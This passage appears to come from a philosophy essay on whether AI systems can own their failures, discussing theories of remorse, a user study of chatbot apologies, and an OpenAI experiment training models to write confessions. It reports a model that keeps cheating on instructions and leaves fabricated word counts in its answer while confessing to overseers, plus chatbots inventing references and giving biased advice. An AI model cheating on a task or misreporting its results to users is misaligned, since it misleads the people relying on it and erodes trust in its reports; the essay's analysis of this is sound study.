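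Neither side makes guilt a condition. Keshet requires that an agent be able to acknowledge or repudiate what it did, which is close to owning a failure, but doesn't mention pain. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come nearest to the question when they discuss the affection and loyalty that usually form part of a person's good. They suggest that a steady disposition to give weight to other people's welfare could play the same role as these feelings. They also mention the Stoics, who identified emotions with judgements about value. One could similarly treat remorse as the judgement that one has wronged somebody, together with a lasting concern to put it right. Irene would then count as remorseful, but if remorse is pained recognition, she has only a substitute for it.

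Rawls gave guilt a larger role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he held that people with a sense of justice are liable to feel guilty when they act unjustly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on his later book *Political Liberalism*, in which he tries to avoid controversial claims about the mind, and they expect that some of their arguments would fail on the earlier account. Someone who prefers the earlier book could say that a system incapable of guilt has no real sense of justice. In response to objections of this kind, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what the missing experience would add to a system that already keeps to fair terms and can justify itself to others. One answer is that guilt prompts people to make amends after a failure, but a system that reliably makes amends without guilt already has what was needed.

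The two papers agree about current systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think these systems lack the moral powers, because the systems understand moral questions far better than they act on that understanding and are "deeply inconstant". Both also doubt that something lasting only a few minutes could be a person, so they agree with Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz that memory matters. But they think engineers could, perhaps soon, deliberately design systems that have the moral powers. Keshet thinks the obstacle is the kind of system engineers are building.

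### Which apologies people prefer

Chatbots apologise to users whether or not philosophers think the apologies are real. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a woman called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who then asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it invented a reference to a research paper. In the third, it gave the wrong time for a reservation because it had ignored the time zone.

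Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added what had caused the mistake, and an empathic one focused on the trouble it might have caused Alice. The correction that followed was always the same. For the reservation, people clearly preferred the explanatory apology. For the career advice, they preferred the empathic one, and had no statistically reliable preference for the explanatory apology over the rote one. For the invented reference, they had no statistically reliable preference among the three.

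When people chose an explanatory apology, about half said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. The explanation for the career advice is a good example, since the chatbot admitted to a "biased assumption" but attributed it to stereotypes in its training data. This may be accurate, just as it may be true that Anna got the train time from an old timetable. But if that is all she tells Ben, she has explained the error without taking responsibility for relying on the timetable.

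When asked whether chatbots have minds, about two thirds of participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness. Yet the less agency people attributed to chatbots, the more likely they were to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that warm words may make up for the missing human presence. People can evidently prefer an expression of sympathy without believing that anyone feels it. Their preference is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot must feel remorse before people will accept its apology, or that a chatbot which sounds sorry is a member of a normative practice.

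The survey also left out the failure that Ufeoshi and colleagues observed. In every conversation, Alice ended up with the right information and was satisfied. No respondent saw the chatbot apologise warmly for an invented reference and then invent another, so the survey can't show how much people would care about the wording after that.

### Confessions that cost nothing

The participants who wanted explanations wanted to know what had gone wrong. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write confessions that report this, and the confessions became almost perfectly accurate even while the model kept cheating.

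These confessions are credible because the model loses nothing by making them, whereas the decorator's apology is credible because it requires a sacrifice that deters cheats from pretending. Suppose that cheating earns a model 10 points and an honest confession earns 5. If the model keeps the 10 points whatever it confesses, it gets 15 for cheating and admitting it, and 10 for cheating and denying it. If a confession cancelled the 10 points, admitting would earn 5 and an undetected denial would still earn 10, so the training would teach the model to lie. The confessions also serve a different purpose, since OpenAI wants to know what the model has already done, while the decorator's customer wants to know what he intends to do.

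Some hospitals do something similar when they promise not to discipline staff who report their own mistakes. If Irene's hospital did this, she could file a full and honest report on the overdose. The hospital would learn a lot from it, but Samir would still be in intensive care with no idea what had happened to him.

It isn't obvious that a model owns its failure by making this kind of confession. A second model could read the same answer, count the words and write an equally accurate report, but nobody would say it was owning up to anything, so accuracy isn't enough. It also isn't enough that the report comes from the model that cheated, since a car can report a fault in its own brakes. Owning a failure also means answering for it, which should show in how an agent deals with the people it has let down.

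In the experiment on sentence lengths, the model admitted in its confession that it hadn't followed the instructions, but it left the false word counts in its answer. Irene would be doing much the same if she reported her mistake honestly to the hospital but recorded on Samir's chart that she had given the correct dose. The training rewarded the answer and the confession separately, so the model had no incentive to make them agree.

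A better test would begin after the confession, with a user who has received only the answer asking whether the sentences are really the right length. If the model insisted that they were, its confession would be useful to OpenAI for monitoring, but the model wouldn't have owned up to the user. If it told her that the counts were false, explained that it had made them up and rewrote the sentences, it would be answering to the person it had misled, even without saying sorry.
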